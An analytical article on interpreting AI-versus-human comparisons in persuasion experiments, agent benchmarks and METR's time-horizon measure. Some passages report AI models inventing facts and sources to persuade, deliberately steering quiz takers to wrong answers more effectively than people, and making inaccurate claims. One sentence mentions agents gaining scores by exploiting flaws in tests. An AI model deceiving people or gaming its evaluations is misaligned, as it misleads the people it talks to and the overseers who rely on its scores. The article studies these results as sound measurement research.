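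In 1963, Glaser distinguished criterion-referenced measures, which rely on "an absolute standard of quality", from norm-referenced measures, which rely on a relative standard (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013, *Limited aspects of reality*). In Popham's example, a pupil spells 90% of a set of difficult words correctly. That score could be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the other pupils spell. The 90% is more useful for deciding whether the pupil needs more practice, and the percentile is more useful for choosing a single pupil for a spelling contest.

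Popham insisted that the labels "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" apply to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. Persuasion results therefore don't have to be reported as percentiles, or agency results as success rates. OpenAI's ProtocolQA results already allow both interpretations because they include scores for o3-mini and the scientists, so readers can compare the model's score with the scientists' or consider it on its own.

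The purpose of a test does affect how people build it, however. A test for ranking candidates has to separate them, so its designers favour questions that some candidates pass and others fail. If a test is meant to check whether students have learned something, it doesn't matter if they all pass. Many agent benchmarks resemble ranking tests. Shepard and Salimans adjusted the difficulty of AutomationBench to suit current models, which is sensible if the aim is to tell models apart. But readers can mistake the resulting percentage for a measure of how much office work an agent can do.

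A score of 54% would mean "about 54% of this kind of work" only if the designers described the work and drew a fair sample of it, including easy jobs. This is close to what Glaser meant by "criterion", which was performance in real activities such as operating a machine. Fulcher and Svalberg complain that later testers used the word to mean a pass mark. Agent benchmarks make the same confusion easy, because passing every automatic check is a pass mark, while the real criterion is whether the customer's record is right and the correct team has been told.

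Absolute scales are hard to compare with one another because they seldom share a unit. Romero and colleagues give the example of short-term memory, which a tester can measure by counting how many two-digit numbers a person remembers. That count can't be compared with a level of skill in another area. Points of attitude change and completed office jobs are just as hard to compare. Comparison with people is attractive partly because it provides a common reference.

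### Relative and absolute risk

Doctors face a similar choice when they describe what a drug does. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, a plan for a study of medical reviews, states one effect in three ways: the drug halves the risk of death, lowers it from 2% to 1%, or prevents one death for every 100 people who take it. Doctors are more inclined to prescribe the drug when they read the first version.

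The persuasion result can also be stated as a ratio or a difference. Laypeople moved their listeners 4.7 points further on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 12.9 points further. The AI was nearly three times as persuasive as laypeople, or 8.2 points more persuasive. If the figures had been 0.47 and 1.29, the ratio would have been the same, but the difference would have been only 0.82 points, which few campaigns would have noticed.

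Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how readers handle the two formats using a real BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. Some visitors read that eating more mushrooms was associated with a 50% lower risk. Others read that about 9 in 100 people who often ate mushrooms had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who seldom did.

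The researchers asked 189 readers of the 50% version to estimate the two absolute risks. The median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the truth, but 97% of the readers got the figures wrong. For the higher risk, they were off by an average of 16 points, while people who had read the absolute version and only had to recall it were off by 6. Readers who get only a relative figure have to guess the absolute ones, and their guesses differ widely. The comparison doesn't show that relative figures confuse people, because recalling a number is easier than guessing one. The guesses might have been worse for a less familiar risk, and few readers of a headline about a persuasion percentile would have any idea how often a Reddit comment changes someone's mind.

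Relative figures also affect decisions. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms, but only 15% would when the same benefit was described in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors judged a drug effective after reading the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% after reading the absolute reduction. Both studies used hypothetical cases, but a systematic review had similar results. The trial plan *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings* reports that people in the reviewed studies understood relative and absolute reductions equally well, but thought the relative ones were larger and more persuasive.

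Comparison doesn't always make an effect look bigger, though. Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021), in *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, showed 250 teachers five descriptions of a single effect, 0.15 SDs on a mathematics test, and let them believe that each described a different teaching programme. The teachers rated each programme's effectiveness from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.89 for "two months of additional progress", 4.43 for a rise in the pass rate from 79% to 83.2%, and 4.19 for the statement that 56% of pupils in the programme scored above the other group's mean.

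That last statement is similar to a percentile, but it did not inflate the effect, because 56% is near the middle of the scale and looks unimpressive. The persuasion percentiles that reach the headlines are in the 80s and 90s. Relative reporting itself is therefore less of a problem than high percentiles reported without an absolute figure.

Medicine also provides a reason to keep the relative figures. According to *A methodological survey*, relative effects tend to be more consistent across studies than absolute ones. For example, a drug may halve the risk of death for many kinds of patient but save far more lives among those at high risk. Similarly, an AI's relative advantage over human writers might carry over from an easy subject to a hard one even if it changed fewer minds on the hard one, but experiments would need to test this.

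### The ceiling

Each of these scales has a maximum. An AI's percentile cannot rise once it outperforms everyone in the comparison group, and an agent's success rate cannot rise once it completes every task. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) argues that any benchmark whose difficulty is set by people or by current AI will soon become circular or too easy. He instead uses pattern-finding puzzles and calculates their difficulty from how much searching is needed to find the rule. Across twelve models, performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The method suits puzzles with a rule to discover, but it has no obvious equivalent for changing a voter's mind.

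Differences in points have a less strict limit, because a listener who already agrees has little room to move. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over humans was 8.7 points among listeners who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable. The researchers think lack of room may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

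The table lists what a reader can't tell from each kind of figure alone.

| Scale | Spread | Difficulty | Comparison group | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile among people | How little the people differ from one another | Whether anyone does the task well | How skilled the people were | How far the AI is ahead of the best person |
| Win rate | Whether a result near 50% comes from a small lead or from a lot of luck | Whether the winning attempt succeeded at all | How strong the human attempts were | Whether the lead is still growing once nearly every pair is a win |
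| Success rate | Whether the agent fails the same tasks every time | How people would score on the same tasks | Which models the designers had in mind when they chose the tasks | Any progress after the agent passes every task that can be passed |
| Difference in points | How much single results vary around the average | How hard the audience was to move | How skilled the people were | How much room the listeners had left to move |

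## Persuasion experiments that include human persuaders

Researchers reported in 2024 that AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people, and by 2026 that it beat champion debaters. The models had improved, but the experiments also compared them with different groups of people and used different measures, so "as persuasive as people" and "more persuasive than people" have meant something different in almost every study.

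### The first reports of parity

In April 2024, Anthropic tested written arguments on policy questions where few people have firm views, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions. For each of 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length from four prompts. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. The persuasiveness score was the average change in rating.

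The human arguments scored highest. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Anthropic described the model as roughly as persuasive as humans. The human writers were not experts in persuasion, although the best one earned a bonus. The model's score was an average over all four prompts, including weaker ones. The most effective prompt overall let the models invent facts and sources, and a propagandist would have used only that one. Neither the human nor the AI arguments changed opinions much, since most readers kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

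Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, replaced the essays with live debates. They recruited 900 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software assigned the sides at random. Some opponents saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

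In the headline result, GPT-4 with this personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Like OpenAI's Reddit figure, this is a share of pairs, not of people who changed their minds, but it excludes pairs in which the two opponents were equally persuasive. The figure is converted from an odds ratio of 1.812, since 1.812/2.812 is 64.4%. That ratio means the odds of ending up in closer agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher against personalised GPT-4 than against a person.

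If 40% of the pairs had tied on the five-point scale, for example, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in 39% of all pairs and less persuasive in 21%. Counting each tie as half a win would give GPT-4 a win rate of 59%.

Without the personal information, GPT-4 was "on par" with people. The odds were 21.9% higher than for a human opponent, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. The same conversion gives 55%, with a range from 46% to 64%. "On par" here meant that the experiment could not rule out a slight loss to people or a win nearly as large as the headline result.

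In absolute terms, both human and AI persuaders did worse. Participants tended to become more attached to the side they had been told to argue for, except after debating personalised GPT-4. GPT-4 without personal information therefore matched human persuaders, but both tended to push their opponents the wrong way. Arguing for a position may harden a person's views, so the debate format probably made persuasion harder for everyone. Even personalised GPT-4 did only 0.36 points better than a human opponent on the five-point scale.

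It is also unclear whether the personal information helped. The original article reported that personalised GPT-4 significantly outperformed the ordinary version, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The advantage over human opponents stands, but the experiment can't show that personalisation caused it.

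### Persuaders with money at stake

Salvi's debaters earned the same whether or not they convinced anyone, so GPT-4 may have beaten people who weren't trying very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. In the main experiment, participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. During the quiz, most of them chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that tried to steer them towards a particular answer. That answer was wrong a random half of the time.

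Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The baseline for these raw success rates is 50%, because the promoted answer was assigned at random and a quiz taker who ignored every message would still have chosen it about half the time. Claude added 17.5 percentage points to that baseline and human persuaders added 9.9. Claude's success rate was therefore only 13% higher than the human rate in relative terms, but its effect was 77% larger.

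Claude's lead was largest when both it and the human persuaders argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers accepted these answers 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% of the time from human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Misleading advice lowered this to 62.4% when it came from a person and 55.1% when it came from Claude.

The lead also depended on the length of the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders did not become less persuasive as the quiz went on. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice less often after seeing through one of its wrong arguments, but seeing through a human persuader made no significant difference. The study would have reported a much larger advantage for AI with a single question, and probably a smaller one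 with 20.

In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, reached 62.6% against 59.3% for people, a difference that was not significant. Despite this overall parity, DeepSeek was significantly better than people at deceptive persuasion, which meant promoting wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). The comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human results came from the first experiment, not from a new group recruited at the same time as DeepSeek's.

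### An average of twelve comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including the debates with GPT-4 and the quiz with Claude, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and people. To put the results on one scale, it expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

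The pooled difference was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If AI and human results vary equally, 0.02 corresponds to a win rate of about 50.6%. This is much tighter evidence of parity than Salvi's, but only for the average. The studies' results varied more than chance would explain, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies. This suggests that the average is near zero at least partly because AI wins in some settings cancel out losses in others, rather than because AI and humans draw in every setting.

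Hölbling and colleagues tested which settings favoured AI. Individually, the model, the subject and the choice between a single message and a conversation made no significant difference. When they analysed all three together, conversations favoured AI more than single messages did, by 0.49 standard deviations. In the same analysis, GPT-3 models also came out ahead of GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The analysis had five adjustable factors and only 12 results, so it may have fitted noise, as the researchers warn.

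The finding is also old for this field. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Nearly half of the participants came from a single study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model included. The meta-analysis is good evidence that AI had no general advantage in the experiments up to then, but it doesn't show how newer models compare with people.

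### One AI result against five groups of people

Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models and recruited better human persuaders. From October 2025 to May 2026, they ran four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. One policy was keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers and leaves an unelected head of state. The software paired participants with a persuader for two to ten turns, which typically took 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Some had a neutral chat with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic, and their results served as the baseline.

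The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The human persuaders came from five groups:

- The random laypeople were 132 Prolific workers who earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- The professional canvassers were 19 employees of a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week ahead.
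- The tournament winners were 87 Prolific workers, from the top tenth or so of 1,154 who had competed in four elimination rounds. They could win up to £1,000, as could the canvassers and debaters.
- The elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policies that every group would argue about, and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.
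- The coached debaters were 43 of the same debaters, who returned after two four-hour sessions with a training tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

The table shows how far each group moved its listeners beyond the neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them. The last column is the AI's effect divided by the group's.

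| Human group | Effect of the group | AI's lead | AI's effect as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 points in the first four rows. The last row comes from a comparison within the second experiment, where the AI did slightly better. The same kind of analysis of the first experiment alone gave a lead over elite debaters of 6.0 points instead of 4.6, so the choice of analysis also affects the size of the lead, though less than the choice of opponents does.

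The AI was nearly three times as persuasive as laypeople, but only about 40% more persuasive than coached debaters. The weakest and strongest human groups differed by 5 points, which is more than the gap between the strongest group and the AI. Reporting either comparison alone would be accurate, but readers would get quite different ideas of how good the AI was depending on which one they saw.

The professional canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, who were Prolific workers with a talent for this task. Job titles were therefore a poor guide to the strength of the opponents, even though "beats professional canvassers" sounds more impressive than "beats Prolific workers". Canvassers normally talk to people in person, so a typed conversation about state pensions may have made little use of their experience.

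The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Even the best individual estimate, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's effect in those experiments. The AI also led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The size and consistency of this lead make it much stronger evidence of an AI advantage than any of the earlier experiments.

After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but their estimated improvement was about one point, which could easily have been chance. Two afternoons is a short time to learn a new style of persuasion, so this result doesn't show that months of practice would fail.

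### A tie at human speed

A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI began to answer in less than a second and wrote 294 words. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI to the second experiment that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and averaged about 51 words per message.

Controlling the length took some arithmetic, because the models didn't reliably obey an instruction to write a certain number of words. The researchers reset the instruction every day:

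new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the goal was 51 words and the model had averaged 60 halfway through, its new target would have been (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5, or 42 words. Messages that were too long early on led to shorter ones later, so the overall average came out close to the debaters'.

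Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Unlike the parity in Salvi's debates, this result rules out all but a small difference in either direction. The limits slightly disadvantaged the AI, because the researchers had based them on the debaters' messages from before the coaching, and by the second experiment the debaters were writing about ten more words per message.

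The researchers think the AI usually has an advantage mainly because of how many facts it can fit into a conversation. An automated system counted checkable statements, such as a figure for the cost of a benefit. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. When the AI was restricted, listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding it was.

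The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups. On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

However, this is a correlation between group averages, and the restriction changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't separate the effects of waiting, brevity and missing facts. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the tie. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a total of between 4 and 5, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made more than twice as many. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they also persuaded people in ways that the count doesn't measure.

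The earlier experiments fit the explanation only loosely. Anthropic kept human and AI arguments to about the same length and found no significant difference. Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and without personal information it didn't significantly outperform people, who wrote more. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question against 14 for people and beat them, but DeepSeek wrote 51 and roughly tied with them. Liu and colleagues compared several features of Claude's messages and found that the use of words of complete certainty, such as "totally", explained its lead better than length or any other feature.

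What counts as a fair contest between a person and an AI depends on the purpose of the comparison. A test of who makes better use of 50 words should give both sides 50 words, and on that test the AI was at human parity with coached champions. A campaign deciding who should run its text chats has no reason to slow the AI down, because writing 294 words in an instant is a real advantage, even though it is different from arguing well. Without that restriction, the AI leads by about 4 points.

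The experiment's design caused some of the speed gap. The website disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. Campaign staff could paste in prepared answers. Speech might change the result even more. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. An AI would have to speak at a similar pace to be understood, so it would lose most of its advantage in word count. All four experiments used text, so it is unknown whether the AI would also lose its advantage in persuasion.

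Some of the unrestricted AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Making many checkable claims can persuade listeners who have no chance to check them.

### Opponents converted and money donated

Hackenburg and colleagues also reported conversion rates, which don't depend on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially opposed a policy, the AI converted 48%, while the human groups converted between 24% and 34%. These are raw success rates with human baselines, so they are easier to compare with agent results than most persuasion figures.

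The conversion rates are also higher than an average shift of 12.9 points might suggest. Someone who starts at 40 on the scale has to move only a little more than 10 points to cross the midpoint, while someone who starts at 5 has to move more than 45. A moderate average shift can therefore convert many people if enough start near the middle. The conversion rate doesn't show how strongly the converts held their new views.

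The same results can be described in several ways. The AI converted twice as many opponents as the least successful human group and about 1.4 times as many as the most successful. It converted 14 to 24 more opponents per hundred than the human groups did. It also failed to convert 52 out of every hundred, in conversations of about 15 minutes on policies that human debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well.

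The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The choice of charity favoured the canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to describe what individual donations achieve.

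People gave 14.7 pence more after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. The paper also describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio compares increases over the neutral chat, not total donations. For both figures to be correct, the canvassers' increase must have been less than 7.4 pence. For example, if people gave 40 pence after the neutral chat, 47 after talking to a canvasser and 61.7 after talking to the AI, the AI would be about three times as effective by this measure but would raise only 31% more per person than a canvasser.

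The ratio is also less certain than the difference, because it is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect, which could be close to zero. The paper's June 2026 version estimated that effect at 6.4 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 12.8, and the AI's at 17.2 pence. If the AI's effect were 17.2 pence, the ratio would be about 1.4 if the canvassers' true effect were 12 pence, and nearly nine if it were 2 pence. The June version estimated the difference at 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The revision raised the difference by more than a third, while the ratio rose only from nearly three to more than three.

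The donations are a better sign of influence than a rating, since people gave up money they could have kept. But the most anyone could lose was £1, and the participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour, partly to read the messages, an advantage most fundraisers don't have. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, both doubt that AI's lead in such studies carries over to the outside world.

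The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. A person deciding how to vote may listen to a sister or a colleague for reasons that have little to do with how many facts they offer. The experiments are strong evidence that AI outperforms unfamiliar people in typed conversations, but they did not test it against anyone the listener already trusted.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants to answer the policy questions again, typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and there was no longer a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it weakens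 their main finding, so there is little reason to suspect they chose the analysis to support it.

The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially. If the laypeople's effect had shrunk in the same proportion as the AI's, the AI's lead over them would have fallen from 8.2 points to 1.2.

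## Agent tests scored by tasks completed

A persuasion experiment ends with a listener's rating or donation. An agent test usually ends with a check of what the agent has left behind, such as the entries in a form or the files in a folder. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, built a test from 100 repetitive computer jobs, such as filing expenses from a stack of receipts or marking a class's exam papers. It has the five parts of a typical agent benchmark:

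1. **Task.** The agent gets a short instruction, for instance to file an expense report from the receipts on the desktop, and has to work out the steps itself.
2. **Environment.** The researchers built 12 working settings, including expense portals, spreadsheets and a note-taking program. They filled these with realistic documents and invented the names and policy numbers.
3. **Check.** The finished work has to match a set of correct entries, which three annotators had cross-checked.
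4. **Pass rule.** The agent gets 1 for a task if it completes all of it, including closing steps such as emailing the form, and 0 otherwise.
5. **Average.** The score is the share of tasks that the agent passed.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 operating the computer directly, completed 11.5% of the tasks, and no other agent reached 3%. Five people who had not helped prepare the test completed 82.6% with the same setup. A different reporting convention would not have removed this difference between agents and people. The gap may have narrowed since, because GPT-5.4 is several versions older than the best models of December 2026.

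In one failed attempt, GPT-5.4 entered only two of the five supporting documents required in an insurance claim. It then started the covering email, typed the subject into the address field and never sent the message. Under the pass rule, this attempt scores 0, the same as if the agent had never opened the form.

### How the pass rule changes the score

Wu and colleagues also reported scores under two more lenient rules. One counts each form field separately, and the other counts each item, such as a receipt with all its details correct.

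| What has to be correct | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| One field | 68% | 88% |
| One item | 51% | 81% |
| The whole task | 12% | 83% |

The agent's score is about three quarters of the human score when counted by field and about a seventh when counted by whole task, and either ratio would be accurate in a headline.

The chance of a mistake grows with the length of a job. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of entering each receipt correctly, it would finish 77% of five-receipt reports without a mistake, but only 36% of twenty-receipt reports. In OS-Marathon the errors are not independent, because a wrong amount also makes the total wrong, and an entry in the wrong place can displace the next one.

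The human scores barely change with the scoring rule, and people did slightly better on whole tasks than on single items. A task passes only if every item in it is right, so this could not happen if both averages covered the same attempts with the same weights. Perhaps long tasks counted for more in one of the averages. The human figure is therefore less precise than it appears, but a discrepancy of a few points can't explain a 71-point gap.

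An agent's score also depends on how many tries it gets and how many must succeed. An agent with an even chance at every task would score 50% on a single try. It would score 94% if one success in four tries were enough, and 6% if all four had to succeed. OpenAI's figure of 37% for o1-preview on MLE-bench is the share of competitions in which the model succeeded at least once in ten tries.

### Scores with and without a human result

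Two older benchmarks of computer use also report human results. OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) tests agents on ordinary desktop tasks, most of which take fewer than 30 steps, and people complete about 72% of them. WebArena (Zhou et al., 2024) uses working copies of websites, and people complete about 78% of its tasks. An agent that scored 72% on OSWorld would match people while failing more than a quarter of the tasks. The same score would be 6 points below people on WebArena and 11 points below on OS-Marathon.

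FrontierCode 2.0, the coding test based on whether maintainers would accept a change, has no human baseline. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in Anthropic's comparison. Human programmers would probably not score 100%, because maintainers also send back code that people write.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that at least one person had completed each task in an early set of agent tasks. This rules out impossible tasks, but not tasks that only one expert in twenty could do.

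A human result can also help researchers work out what makes a task difficult. In OS-Marathon, GPT-5.4 got 69% of items right when a job involved two programs, 35% with three and 32% with four. People's scores fell only from 83% to 80% and then 76%. Because people's scores fell much less, the agent's decline seems to reflect a particular weakness in combining information from several programs, rather than just a general increase in difficulty.

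A model that matches people on a benchmark may still be of little use for other work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models had outscored people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018, when the models were still useless for most work.

Raw success rates are most informative for comparing how much work agents get done on the same tasks, under the same rule. They leave out what the work cost and how much help would have turned a failure into a success. In OS-Marathon, Wu and colleagues estimate that the cheapest agent with a non-trivial score costs roughly $5 to $10 per task. Giving a GPT-5-based agent a record of one person doing a small part of each job raised its success rate on single items from 25% to 41%. A new employee would normally get such a demonstration, so the lower figure may understate what the agent could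 do in an office.

### Why the scores stay low

Designers often choose benchmark tasks because current models fail them. Kwa and colleagues warn that this biases comparisons with people. They give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions that were filtered against the best models of the time.

The bias can be large even when a benchmark includes a human baseline. Suppose a model and a group of people can each do 700 of 1,000 office tasks, and which tasks people fail is independent of which ones the model fails. The designers test the model on all 1,000 tasks and keep only the 300 it fails. If the model fails those tasks again, it scores 0% and people score about 70%, even though the two were at parity on the full set. Keeping only the tasks that people failed would have reversed the scores.

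The selection lowers scores most for the model the designers used and for models with similar weaknesses. Newer models may have different weaknesses, and before long they often pass nearly every task.

When that happens, a benchmark stops being useful for telling models apart, and someone builds a harder one. Second Thoughts points out that scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so a series of benchmarks gives no long-term trend. A reader who looks only at the current test will nearly always see agents failing a large share of their tasks.

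Even on a single benchmark, the significance of a score increase is hard to judge. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can roughly rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. An increase from 0% to 5% would be huge if the task were making scientific breakthroughs, but trivial if it were filing receipts.

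### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate, rather than the share of tasks it completes. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Collect tasks of very different lengths.** Kwa and colleagues began with 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the agent has to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four, which takes a person 3 seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times as fast.
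2. **Time people on them.** Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours and two others fail, the task counts as a two-hour task, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. The two failures don't affect the result.
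3. **Run the agent.** It attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Some tasks have a score that is a matter of degree, so the researchers set a pass mark for them. Reviewers then look for attempts in which the agent gained its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.
4. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

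The curve is the Rasch formula with an adjustable slope, where the logarithm of the human time stands for difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon for ability. Without the logarithms, it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^s)

When the task's length equals the horizon, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The exponent s, the slope, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

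Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much depends on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record in late 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points imply a slope of about 0.58, which gives the following predictions:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance of success |
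|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Opus 4.5 set a record with its 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a smaller gap than Opus 4.5's.

The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

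The method works because the time a task takes humans predicts well whether agents will succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original study, suggests that agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills that single steps require. OS-Marathon's results fit that explanation. But Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on messier ones, such as those where the situation changes while the agent is working.

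The choice of tasks affects a time horizon less than it affects an ordinary success rate. Adding very hard tasks lowers an ordinary benchmark score but should leave METR's time horizon roughly unchanged, as long as the curve describes those tasks well. METR's main task set was also designed to reflect realistic work rather than to be as hard as possible, and its shortest tasks were written before the developers saw how agents did on them.

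### A fixed standard measured in human time

Agent time horizons use people's times only to measure how hard the tasks are. The agent has to succeed on 50% or 80% of attempts, a standard that is fixed in advance and does not depend on how often people succeed. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent is as good as a person given five hours.

A mountain signpost that gives three hours to a hut similarly uses an ordinary walker's pace to describe the route. Someone who sets out for the hut ten times and reaches it five times has a 50% horizon of three hours, but nobody would say they had matched the ordinary walker.

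Comparing the horizon with human performance requires knowing how often people succeed at five-hour tasks. An agent with a five-hour horizon is at human parity at that length only if people complete about half of those tasks. People often fail such tests. In the original study, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 recorded attempts at the main set of tasks, so other analysts have since reanalyzed the data using human success rates as the baseline.

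The scale also depends on whose time is measured. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At those ratios, an agent with a five-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of between 17 minutes and an hour in maintainers' time.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, which can also be mistaken for how long an agent can work on its own. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person five hours in an hour or less. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

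### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

The results still depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random variation between runs. Progress looked faster because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated time for the horizon to double, counting models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

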